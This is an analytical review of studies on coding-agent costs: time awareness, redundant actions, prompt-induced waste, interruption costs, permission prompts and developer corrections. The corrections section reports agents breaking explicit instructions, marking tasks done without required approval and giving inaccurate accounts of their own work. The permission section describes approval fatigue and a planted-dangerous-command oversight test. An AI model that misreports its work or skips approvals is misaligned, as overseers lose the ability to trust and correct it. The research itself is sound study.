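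*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) examines the time that passes between messages. In its dataset, an agent has already looked something up, and the user asks a follow-up question after a short or long pause. The agent must either answer from the earlier result or check again. After an hour, it should check a stock price again but not the radius of the Earth. Human annotators chose the better action, and the dataset includes only the 3,016 cases in which they clearly agreed.

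Eighteen models were tested with a score on which random guessing gets 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, as expected. With a timestamp on every message, none passed 65%. Timestamps led most models to check more often in all cases, including those where the old answer was fine. Telling the models the length of the pause, so that they didn't have to subtract, helped little.

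The reasoning traces of one model family, Qwen3, suggest why, since fewer than 4% of them contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect, and detailed rules with examples helped mainly the stronger reasoning models. But training on human choices produced large gains in open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence here for a gap in training, although the training may also have taught the models how quickly different kinds of information go out of date.

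In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used up time at a rate of 150 words a minute. Both agents knew this, so they could in principle have worked out the time left by counting words. They reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when told only the total time, and in 32% when told the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was on turns instead of seconds, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time.

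The countdown closed part of the gap, and the agents' behavior under turn limits shows that they knew how to bargain. The failure of the other 68% is harder to attribute to missing information. Sehgal and colleagues found that verbal signs of urgency sometimes worked better than the number of seconds, which suggests that the agents had the number but didn't treat it as a reason to settle.

The closest test for coding agents is whether they work for as long as they are told to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and made sure it could check a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times longer and Fable 1.9 times. Most of the difference remained when the researchers swapped the harnesses,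 so it comes mainly from the models.

An agent that can check a clock may still have no measure of elapsed time until it does so. In one run with a limit of 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from that point and answered at 15 minutes. A harness that stamped the time on every message wouldn't have helped during those ten minutes, because no message arrived.

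Running for the requested time also doesn't mean an agent is limiting costs. The researchers read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agentic tasks and found that 14 slept after appearing to finish and 24 re-checked earlier work. The longest requested times produced higher scores than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks. An operator paying by the hour would often be better off with an agent that, like Fable, stops when it judges its work done.

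### The operator's attention

Token counts and clock times exist somewhere in the system, but much of the evidence of how an interruption affects the operator is in the operator's head. Garikaparthi counts a user's response time among the delays that a model has no grounding to estimate, and response time is easier to estimate than an interruption's other effects.

An agent about to ask a question normally doesn't know whether the operator is busy. It sees only the conversation, where a developer debugging a failed payment system looks the same as one with nothing to do. A late reply doesn't help much, since the operator may have been concentrating, at lunch or annoyed by the question. Without timestamps, the agent doesn't even know that the reply was late.

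An agent also doesn't know how many other agents are asking the same operator questions. Suppose an operator runs ten agents, each asks one question an hour, and each question takes five minutes of the operator's attention. The operator loses 50 minutes of every hour, even though each agent asks only one question in that time. No agent could discover this from its own context, however well it reasoned.

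The time an operator needs to recover from an interruption is the cost least visible to the agent. After the agent receives its answer, the operator goes back to other work and tries to remember where they left off, but the agent sees none of this. In the earlier password example, the system log recorded that a dialog had appeared, but not what the operator was doing at the time.

### What training on test results teaches

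Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and making the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely. For coding, the score is often whether the tests pass. A common method runs the agent several times on one task and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the actions in that attempt.

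The table shows four attempts at a fix worth $40. The third column scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The last column is that score minus the attempt's cost as a fraction of $40.

| Attempt | Cost | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, tests and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | $1 | +0.50 | +0.61 |
| Passes | $8 | +0.50 | +0.43 |
| Fails | $3 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Fails | $9 | −0.50 | −0.59 |

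If training scores an attempt only by whether it passes the tests, it encourages a success that costs $8 as much as one that costs $1. If long attempts pass more often, training makes them more likely, whatever they cost. Showing the agent a running token count wouldn't change this, because the score doesn't depend on the count.

Outcome-only training can put some pressure on a model to be brief. If the developer cuts off attempts at a maximum length and counts the unfinished ones as failures, training penalizes attempts that would exceed the limit, but it gives no extra reward for finishing well under it.

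In a training environment where nobody answers questions, asking one wastes a turn, and the model learns to guess. If a simulated user answers instantly and without penalty, the model learns that asking has no downside. Neither environment includes the five minutes that a question takes from a real operator.

It is difficult to tell from behaviour which laboratories penalize models for using tokens or asking questions during training. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that control over running time may come from training that emphasizes duration instructions, but they didn't test this, and better instruction-following in general could produce the same results. Their experiments, like the token studies of commercial models, examined finished models rather than the rewards used to train them, so they don't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic applies such penalties. A reward for keeping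 to a duration would also differ from a penalty for using tokens or asking questions. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, *Timely Machine* rewards models for using their whole time budget, which teaches them to keep to the time given and, if anything, discourages them from using less.

### Is this only missing instrumentation?

An engineer could reasonably object that most of this is an omission in the harness, which can supply meters, clocks and calendars.

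| What the agent lacks | What a harness could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and money spent | The provider's usage figures | Nothing, for past spending |
| Time since the last message | A timestamp | How much the delay matters |
| Tokens still needed | A forecast from past runs | Precision, especially before the run starts |
| Whether the operator is busy | Calendar entries, recent keyboard activity | Whether the operator is concentrating |
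| Other agents' questions | A shared queue | Questions from tools outside the queue |
| Recovery time | An estimate from when earlier work resumed | A direct measurement |

The objection is right about the input gap, and it also applies to some of the estimation gap, because the agent doesn't have to do the estimating itself. Ouyang and colleagues' forecaster updated its prediction after every call, which took about 33 milliseconds in total per run and required no extra calls to a language model. A harness could show the agent that forecast as easily as a running total.

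Some researchers think instruments are not enough. *Timely Machine* argues that awareness of time should be an intrinsic ability, and Garikaparthi calls for deeper solutions than timestamps. *ChronoState* (2026) tries something in between. It passes elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel outside the prompt, but was tested in a controlled setting without a full agent loop. Agents with an elapsed-time tool gave near-perfect answers, so a new architecture seems hard to justify just for knowing what time it is.

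The objection fails because of the training gap. The models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had timestamps but mostly left them out of their reasoning, and most of the negotiations with a visible countdown still ended without a deal. A visible figure helps a model that already tries to stay within its limits. Instructions can partly produce that behavior, more in some models than in others, as the difference between Astra and Fable shows. Where instructions are not enough, the developer has to train the model to respond to the figure, or the harness has to act on it automatically.

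## Where the compute goes in measured runs

A coding agent spends most of its calls finding the problem and trying to fix it. Bai and colleagues, who found that their agents were poor at forecasting their own token use, also recorded what the agents did. They divided each Claude Sonnet 4.5 run into five phases.

| Phase | Typical work | Share of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Planning, preparing the environment, reproducing the bug | 10.0% |
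| Explore | Searching the code, reading files, finding the cause | 30.4% |
| Fix | Editing, debugging, refining the patch | 33.5% |
| Validate | Running tests, checking for new faults | 16.6% |
| Closeout | Final checks, cleaning up, writing a summary | 9.5% |

Re-reading cached history was the largest cost in every phase. In one run that Bai and colleagues traced call by call, this cost rose steadily, and jumps in cost came when the agent added new text to its context, such as a file or a page of test output.

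The average agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about a coding problem, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about what a piece of code does.

### Differences between tasks and between runs

Eight models attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times each. Averaged over those attempts, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. Developers' difficulty ratings predicted how tasks ranked by token use only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Nearly 7% of the tasks they rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

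The same model can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Bai and colleagues report differences of up to 30 times between runs, but on average the largest of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest. The twofold figure is the better guide for an ordinary job, and the thirtyfold one matters mainly to an operator deciding whether to run an agent without a limit.

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost to see whether the extra tokens helped. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In their introduction, they write that accuracy falls at the highest costs, but that decline appears in a separate analysis of output tokens. The main analysis supports only the levelling off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

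The extra compute may still have improved results. A run often uses more compute because the agent's first idea failed, so high-compute runs are more likely to have been going badly already. Ranking runs of the same task controls for the task's difficulty but not for these early failures. If the harness had stopped every run once it had used as much compute as the run that used least, it would probably have lost some fixes that came late.

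The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all eight solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve. This is plausible, but even an agent that stopped at the right moment would need to explore more on harder tasks.

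Some of the gap in token use between models comes from how they work. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks, and the models' ranking by token use was much the same on the tasks they all solved. About half of the more expensive models' file views and edits on those tasks were repeats.

### Three kinds of repeated work

A repeated view isn't necessarily wasted, since the file may have changed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues at Purdue University used narrower definitions in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026). They collected 1,200 runs by giving 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks to each of four agents. One was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The other three were Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus, each running in Mini-SWE-Agent, an open-source harness that works entirely through shell commands.

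Their software looks for three behaviours:

- Re-reading code. For each retrieval that returns at least five non-empty lines, the detector searches backwards for an earlier retrieval that already contained all of them. If there is one, it counts the later retrieval as redundant.
- Rewriting near-identical scripts. The detector removes blank lines and comments, ignores scripts of fewer than five lines, and compares each script with earlier ones. It divides the number of lines two scripts share by the number of different lines in both together, a measure called Jaccard similarity, and counts a repeat at 0.60 or above. Two 20-line scripts with 15 lines in common just qualify, because 15/25 is 0.60.
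- Re-running tests. The detector splits the run at every change to the code under repair. Between two changes, it keeps the last execution of each test and counts the earlier ones as redundant.

A flagged action uses compute for the model's reasoning, the command and its output, and for keeping all three in the context of later calls.

| Agent | Tasks affected | Re-reading, share of cost | Similar scripts | Repeated tests | All three |
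|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.00% | 5.01% | 1.02% | 0.83% | 6.86% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.33% | 8.42% | 9.57% | 3.17% | 21.16% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 98.00% | 7.88% | 8.85% | 5.39% | 22.12% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 96.67% | 11.41% | 7.91% | 3.43% | 22.75% |

With the same main model, the flagged share was three times as high in Mini-SWE-Agent as in Claude Code. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the tools. Claude Code's editing tool returns the changed lines, whereas a shell command can fail to change anything without reporting an error, so the agent rereads the file to check. Claude Code's standing instructions also discourage it from creating files, which prevents most of the script copies.

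The flagged share nonetheless predicts total cost poorly. Claude Code cost 52 cents a task and Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 cost 55 cents, with similar success rates. If the two differed only in their flagged actions, Claude Code should have been noticeably cheaper.

### One run in detail

In the task Django-13158, the agent has to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The method `none()` should return an empty result, but it didn't when called on combined database queries. Claude Code solved the task, and the three behaviours took 17.25% of what it spent.

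Claude Code first sent a subagent, a second model working in its own context, to explore the code and report back with a summary. The main agent then read 20 lines of one file and 85 of another that the subagent had already retrieved, which accounted for 6.96% of the cost. These reads were sensible for the main agent, which had never seen the lines. The waste arose because the subagent returned a summary when the next step needed the code. Half of Claude Code's redundant reads across the study arose this way.

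Next, the agent wrote four short scripts to reproduce the fault, with 21 lines in common. They accounted for 7.10% of the cost. Each script differed from the last because the previous one had hit an obstacle, such as a missing database table or an operation that Django doesn't allow on combined queries. The agent learned something from the four attempts, but it could have avoided writing out the shared lines every time by saving one script and editing it.

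The last 3.19% of the compute is the hardest to justify. The agent ran one group of tests eight times with a command that couldn't find the test module. It got the same error each time, so the seven runs after the first gave it almost no new information. It then looked at how Django organises its tests and found the project's own test runner, and all 31 tests passed.

### Three attempts to reduce the waste

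Hu and colleagues tried three remedies on another 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer jobs. They tested each remedy with four agents on both benchmarks, for eight trials per remedy. The table counts only changes in cost that were large compared with the variation between repeated runs.

| Remedy | Trials with a clear saving | Trials with a clear increase | Size of the clear changes |
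|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGraph, an index of the code | 0 | 4 | 8.39% to 28.14% more |
| Rules written by an agent | 3 | 0 | 8.86% to 22.32% less |
| Rules written by the researchers | 6 | 0 | 7.88% to 41.73% less |

CodeGraph lets an agent look up a function and the code that calls it, instead of searching through files. In Claude Code, it cut redundant reading by more than 75% on both benchmarks, but cost rose by 8.30% on Verified (within the noise) and by 12.19% on Pro. On the Verified tasks, each index query returned about 5,200 tokens on average, against roughly 300 for an ordinary retrieval. The agent also stopped using its subagents, which ran on a model at a third of the price, and did the same amount of reading on the more expensive model. With MiniMax-M3, Mini-SWE-Agent still ran nearly all its ordinary searches and queried the index as well.

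For the second remedy, a model examined earlier runs and wrote 23 to 41 rules for each agent. Many were too specific to help elsewhere, such as those for handling unusual characters in a shell command. Producing the rules cost between $4 and $38 per agent. When Hu and colleagues spread that cost over the 300 test tasks, only one trial still showed a clear saving, and both Qwen trials showed clear cost increases. For an operator with thousands of tasks, the added cost per task would be negligible.

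The researchers' own rules were seven general principles that tell the agent to state what it expects to find before reading a file, reuse what it already has, save test output instead of running the test again, and do something different when repeated actions bring no new evidence. The rules saved the most with Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent, where they cut the cost by 41.73% on Verified and 33.00% on Pro, and the success rate hardly changed. With Claude Code, they cut the cost by 13.94% on Verified, but its success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, and they saved nothing measurable on Pro.

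The 42% saving is about twice the 21% that the detectors had flagged for the same agent on the earlier tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that skipping an action also shortens the history that later calls re-read and can remove the reasoning that would have followed. But under the seventh principle, a stuck agent should also submit its best solution even if it can't fully verify it. This saves money outside the three behaviours, and it is uncomfortably close to the early stopping that Fu complained of. A benchmark that scores only hidden tests might not reveal the errors that the missing checks would have caught.

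The human-written rules took no tokens to produce, but somebody had to study the results of 1,200 runs to write them. Hu and colleagues don't count that work.

### Waste that the operator asks for

Some extra work comes from the request itself. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Weinberger and Hozez of the company PointFive varied the wording of 24 small coding tasks while keeping the tasks the same. They preregistered the hypotheses and thresholds for their main study, which comprises 4,644 runs with six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5, in Claude Code and in a much smaller harness called PI.DEV.

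Agents used the most compute when instructed to develop several distinct approaches, compare them and implement the best. This instruction multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. In a larger comparison that included paraphrases of the instruction, the success rate was 95.2% with it and 96.5% without it. The models typically worked out about three extra solutions in their reasoning and discarded them. Weinberger and Hozez inspected the cases where the instruction seemed to make a failing task succeed. They found none in which a discarded approach had revealed a solution that an ordinary run had looked for and missed.

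| Instruction | Reasoning tokens compared with the plain request |
|---|---|
| Compare several approaches | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be absolutely certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Restate the same requirements at length | About the same |
| Make the smallest sufficient change, then stop | About the same, half for one model |

So compute use depends on the work a request demands and hardly at all on its length. But the economical wording in the last row led to hidden-test failures in three of five runs on a separate task with an ambiguous description, because the agent never opened the file that contained the requirements. The plain request led to no such failures.

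These tasks involve fewer than four files each, and the models nearly always solved them, so no instruction could have raised the success rate much. Hardly any task offered a real choice between designs, so an operator who wants designs compared should still ask for that.

Weinberger and Hozez also report that runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none. That figure pools runs from both harnesses, and Claude Code was far more expensive than PI.DEV on these tasks and much more likely to run tests, so the harness probably accounts for some of the difference. When they changed only the wording, the demand for certainty added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the tests had passed. In 94% of all runs, the agent never reran a passed test unless it had made an edit since.

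The choice of harness affected cost more than wording did. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as PI.DEV. It sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with each call and took two to seven times as many turns. On a job that needs one small edit, its 16,000 to 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions account for most of the cost. The ratio should be smaller on larger jobs. Hu and colleagues found nearly equal costs for Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, which suggests the same, although Mini-SWE-Agent is a different harness from PI.DEV.

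A harness's default reasoning effort can also be too high. Weinberger and Hozez adjusted the effort to the task for Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek Harness, which cut the average cost from 28 cents to 7 cents, and all 15 runs still succeeded. The same method saved about 19% in Claude Code. Most of these tasks were designed to provoke waste, so the savings would probably be smaller on an ordinary workload.

### When more spending helps

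Weinberger and Hozez ran a separate experiment on 25 harder SWE-bench tasks, each with a known fix that touches at least two files and 40 lines. They set the model's reasoning effort themselves, which avoids the problem that runs tend to use more compute when they go badly.

| Model | Measure | Low effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Tasks solved | 12 | 19 | 17 |
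| Sonnet 5 | Cost per solved task | $1.76 | $2.32 | $3.00 |
| Opus 5 | Tasks solved | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Opus 5 | Cost per solved task | $0.75 | $1.89 | $3.62 |

Moving Sonnet 5 from low to high effort raised the total bill from about $21 to $44 and produced seven more fixes, at roughly $3.30 for each additional fix. If a fix is worth $40, as in the earlier examples, the additional fixes were worth far more than they cost. But the average cost per solved task also rose, so an operator who looked only at that average would have chosen low effort.

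For Opus 5, the same change cost about $21 more and produced one extra fix, which could easily be chance. Extra-high effort cost even more and solved fewer tasks with both models. One Opus run at that setting expanded its changes until it broke passing tests, and another ran out of time without producing a patch.

The exact numbers deserve little trust because the study used only 25 tasks. When Weinberger and Hozez re-ran ten tasks that had produced different results at different effort settings, six were solved at both settings. The main planned comparison, between low and extra-high effort, was not statistically significant. The gain for Sonnet 5 at high effort was significant, but it was a secondary comparison.

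### Runaway spending

A few runs go badly wrong, which the averages don't show. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, on the task Django-11141, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 had a patch in place by step 66, but one test still failed because it checked for the old behaviour that the task was meant to remove. The agent worked this out, but couldn't decide whether its instructions allowed it to change the test. It ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without editing the patch again, until it reached the 250-step limit and failed. An operator could have answered the question in a few seconds, but the agent had no operator to ask because it was running on a benchmark.

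Weinberger and Hozez found runs with 77 to 79 failed tool calls when they used the GLM model in Claude Code. The agent kept running into the harness's permission rules, and the repeated refusals helped neither the model nor the operator. The same thing happened when they reworded the task, so they attribute the failures to the harness rather than the request.

The best-known corporate case is Uber. Hu and colleagues, citing a May 2026 *Fortune* article, report that the company used up its annual AI coding budget in four months. The article's headline refers more broadly to Uber's entire AI budget for 2026, and says its chief operating officer was questioning whether the spending was worth it. Spending at three times the planned rate shows that the forecast was bad, but not that the money was wasted, because the same bill could come from agents repeating themselves or from many more engineers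 finding them useful.

### How much of the spending is waste

Hu and colleagues' detectors flag between 7% and 23% of the cost and leave the rest unclassified. Actual waste could be higher or lower than the flagged share. Some flagged actions were useful, like the test re-runs that recovered an error message from truncated output. The detectors also miss a lot of waste, including irrelevant files that the agent read only once and long reasoning about a wrong diagnosis.

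A stricter test is to remove some spending and see whether success falls. By that test, about 42% of the cost was avoidable for Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent on the Verified tasks, with success judged only by the benchmark's tests. With the same model in Claude Code, at most 14% was avoidable, with a small loss of success. Neither figure applies to coding agents in general, because the result depends heavily on the harness and how well it was set up to begin with.

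Failed runs are harder to judge because an attempt can be worth making even if it fails. In the earlier example, a $3 attempt has a 15% chance of producing a $40 fix. A hundred such attempts cost $300 and produce, on average, 15 fixes worth $600, for a gain of $300. Counting every failed attempt as waste would still classify $255, or 85% of the spending, as waste.

Every token that the models used on the 100 unsolved tasks in Bai and colleagues' study went to a failed attempt, but continuing was sometimes a reasonable bet at the time. Identifying those cases requires estimating the chance of success at each point where the agent continued. Weinberger and Hozez propose training a small model to make such estimates but haven't tested one.

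## What interruptions, approvals and corrections cost people

The earlier examples assumed that a question takes five minutes of attention, worth $5. Studies of office work give some idea of how much an interruption disrupts people, although they predate coding agents. Large records from people who use the agents in their daily work now cover approvals and corrections.

### Interrupted office work

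In *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that ran IT and accounting services for bond managers. A researcher shadowed each person for about three days and timed their activities to the second. The researchers then grouped the activities into "working spheres", units of work with a common purpose, such as fixing a client's application or preparing a proposal.

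People spent an average of 11 minutes on one set of related tasks before they finished, switched or were interrupted. Interruptions cut short 57% of these stretches, and in about half of those cases people interrupted themselves.

In one study, people welcomed interruptions about their current work and disliked those that pulled them into a different project. The same question from a coding agent can therefore help or annoy its operator. An operator who is watching the agent work probably has the answer in mind, while one who started the agent to free up time for another project has to leave that project to reply.

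People who sat next to their teammates were interrupted more often than people who sat apart, but they also worked in slightly longer stretches (12 minutes rather than 10). Mark and colleagues suggest that nearby teammates could hear when someone was busy and waited for a natural break. A coding agent usually can't tell when its operator is busy, so it can't time its interruptions this way.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question about human resources or something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

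| Interruptions | Minutes spent on the emails | Average errors | Stress, out of 20 | Frustration, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 1.94 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| On the same topic | 20.3 | 1.93 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| On another topic | 20.6 | 1.84 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

People did the emails faster when someone kept interrupting them, wrote slightly less, and made no more mistakes. The times exclude the interruptions, so people didn't necessarily finish sooner overall. The researchers think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this made them more stressed. If that is right, an employer who measured only output would miss the added stress.

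However, writing short emails from a fact sheet takes little concentration, and a developer tracing a fault through several files has more to lose track of. The laboratory results also conflict. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports that interruptions lengthened the task and had no effect on stress, contradicting the earlier finding on both points.

Software can also record interruptions without an observer in the room. Iqbal and Horvitz's *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007) logged which applications and windows people used and when email and message alerts arrived, to study how people suspended and resumed tasks. Their *Notifications and Awareness* (2010) followed people for two weeks, with and without email notifications, because people also learn things they want to know from alerts. An agent's notice that it has finished is useful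 in the same way, since without it the operator may keep checking the terminal.

### The 23-minute figure

Articles about productivity often claim that a person needs 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a notice about a Forbes article, says it takes that long to "fully regain focus" and credits Gloria Mark. In NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023), the writer searched for the source and ended up at the paper on the 2008 email experiment, which doesn't contain the figure.

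The figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds appears in an interview that Mark gave to Gallup. She and her colleagues had shadowed 36 people, who resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after that long on average. In the 2005 paper, 24 people resumed 77.2% of theirs on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

Both numbers measure how long people stayed away from a task, and they mostly spent that time doing something else. In the 2005 study, people worked in an average of 2.26 other spheres before they came back. At 11 minutes per sphere, that takes about 25 minutes, almost the entire gap. This estimate is rough because the 11-minute average excludes breaks and routine organising, but it suggests that people did not spend 23 minutes trying to concentrate. Neither number measures how well people concentrated once they returned.

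The average also doesn't represent a typical absence well. The standard deviation in the 2005 study was 55 minutes, more than twice the mean, so a few very long absences must have raised the average.

Taking the popular 23-minute figure literally would price an agent's question at $23 instead of $5. The agent that needed to know a project's database version could then justify spending $20 on a search to avoid asking. Counting only the half minute it takes to type a reply would make the estimate too low, since people told Mark and colleagues that after a change of subject they sometimes forgot what they had been doing and repeated work. Five minutes is still a guess, but these studies give no reason to replace it with 23.

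### Permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But they reject plans for many reasons besides danger, and they can tell much more about where the work is going from a plan than from a single shell command.

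A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was about to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers had stopped.

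The percentages in press reports match the original post. It is less certain how far they apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful, although they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product, and a low human score supported its argument.

The decline from 17% to 5% also needs some caution, because each tester saw one dangerous command and the two figures therefore come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show it. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50, and the catch rate would fall even if nobody got tired. Fatigue is still the more natural explanation for most of a drop that large.

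We can estimate the cost of approval prompts from the rate at which people catch dangerous commands. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes five seconds to deal with. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, they go through about 7,350 prompts for each one they stop. That takes ten hours, or $610 at $60 an hour. If they catch 5%, it takes 20,000 prompts, 28 hours and $1,670. That is worth paying to save a production database but not some scratch files, and people in this example get the same prompts for both.

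Many users have decided that approval prompts aren't worth the interruption. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. About 62% had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. When prompts appear too often, operators may turn them off and lose the protection they provide.

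### Corrections in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers corrected their agents in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. Most of the sessions came from coding editors such as Cursor, and the rest came from agents that run in a terminal.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and listed the episodes in which the agent's work departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. An episode counted only if the developer had objected in the conversation and the model quoted the passages that showed it. In a second pass, the model removed episodes that the quotations didn't support, which reduced the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. In a separate check of 30 sessions, they found that the method caught most of the episodes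 it should have.

The model also labelled what had gone wrong. An episode could have more than one label.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% |
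| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

The broken instructions included some about when to check with the developer. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, even when the developer repeated the instruction. Others marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer had asked to give first. Tang and colleagues don't count either group separately, so their study shows that agents make both mistakes but not how often.

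Inaccurate reports from an agent slow review because the operator can't rely on its closing message. In one session, a developer asked for a full check of a task, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete and working. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error about a missing column.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost effort and trust but the system was not damaged. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. The exact split is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The model's labels matched those of human experts less often for severity than for any other category, at 64%, and the experts themselves had initially agreed on only 71% of cases. A second model disagreed with the first mainly about whether an episode counted as lost effort or as easily reversed damage. Both models put damage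 that was hard to reverse below 2%.

The log showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the remaining 5.52%. The 2.99% figure doesn't measure how often agents notice their own mistakes, because the study included only episodes in which the developer complained and so left out mistakes the agent caught first.

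For the same reason, the study misses developers who fix the code themselves or close the window without saying anything. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide small coding errors more than violated instructions, because small errors are easy to fix by hand. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical. In these logs, the number of detected episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

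*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted objections turn by turn. Its current dataset has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. An earlier release supplied 5,785 of the sessions in the study above, so the two studies are not independent. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they corrected its output, rejected it or reported that something had failed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

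Baumann and colleagues found an objection in nearly every second turn, while Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per user message in terminal sessions, about a ninth of that rate. The second count is lower partly because several complaints can belong to one episode, and because Tang and colleagues dropped any case they couldn't support with evidence from the log. Many of the objections are probably also ordinary steering, such as a developer seeing the first version and asking for something different. Baumann and colleagues also found that 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. Steering still takes attention, so the higher rate is the better guide to how often an operator has to respond with something other than "go on". The lower rate is the better guide to how often the agent has clearly gone wrong.

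### How many agents one person can serve

Running several agents at once saves an operator time only if they don't all need attention together. Researchers in human-robot interaction have a simple formula for the number of robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot does useful work without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone. Adding one for the first robot gives the total the person can run.

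If a coding agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of its operator's time, the operator can serve 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. This assumes that the operator can switch between agents instantly. If the operator needs 2 minutes at each contact to remember what the agent was doing, each contact takes 5 minutes, and the number of agents the operator can serve falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, which rounds down to 3.

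An operator who keeps all five agents anyway needs 25 minutes to attend to each of them once. In that time, each agent works for 12 minutes, waits 8 minutes for the operator and then has the operator's attention for 5. That wait is also long enough for the prompt cache to expire at Anthropic's default setting.

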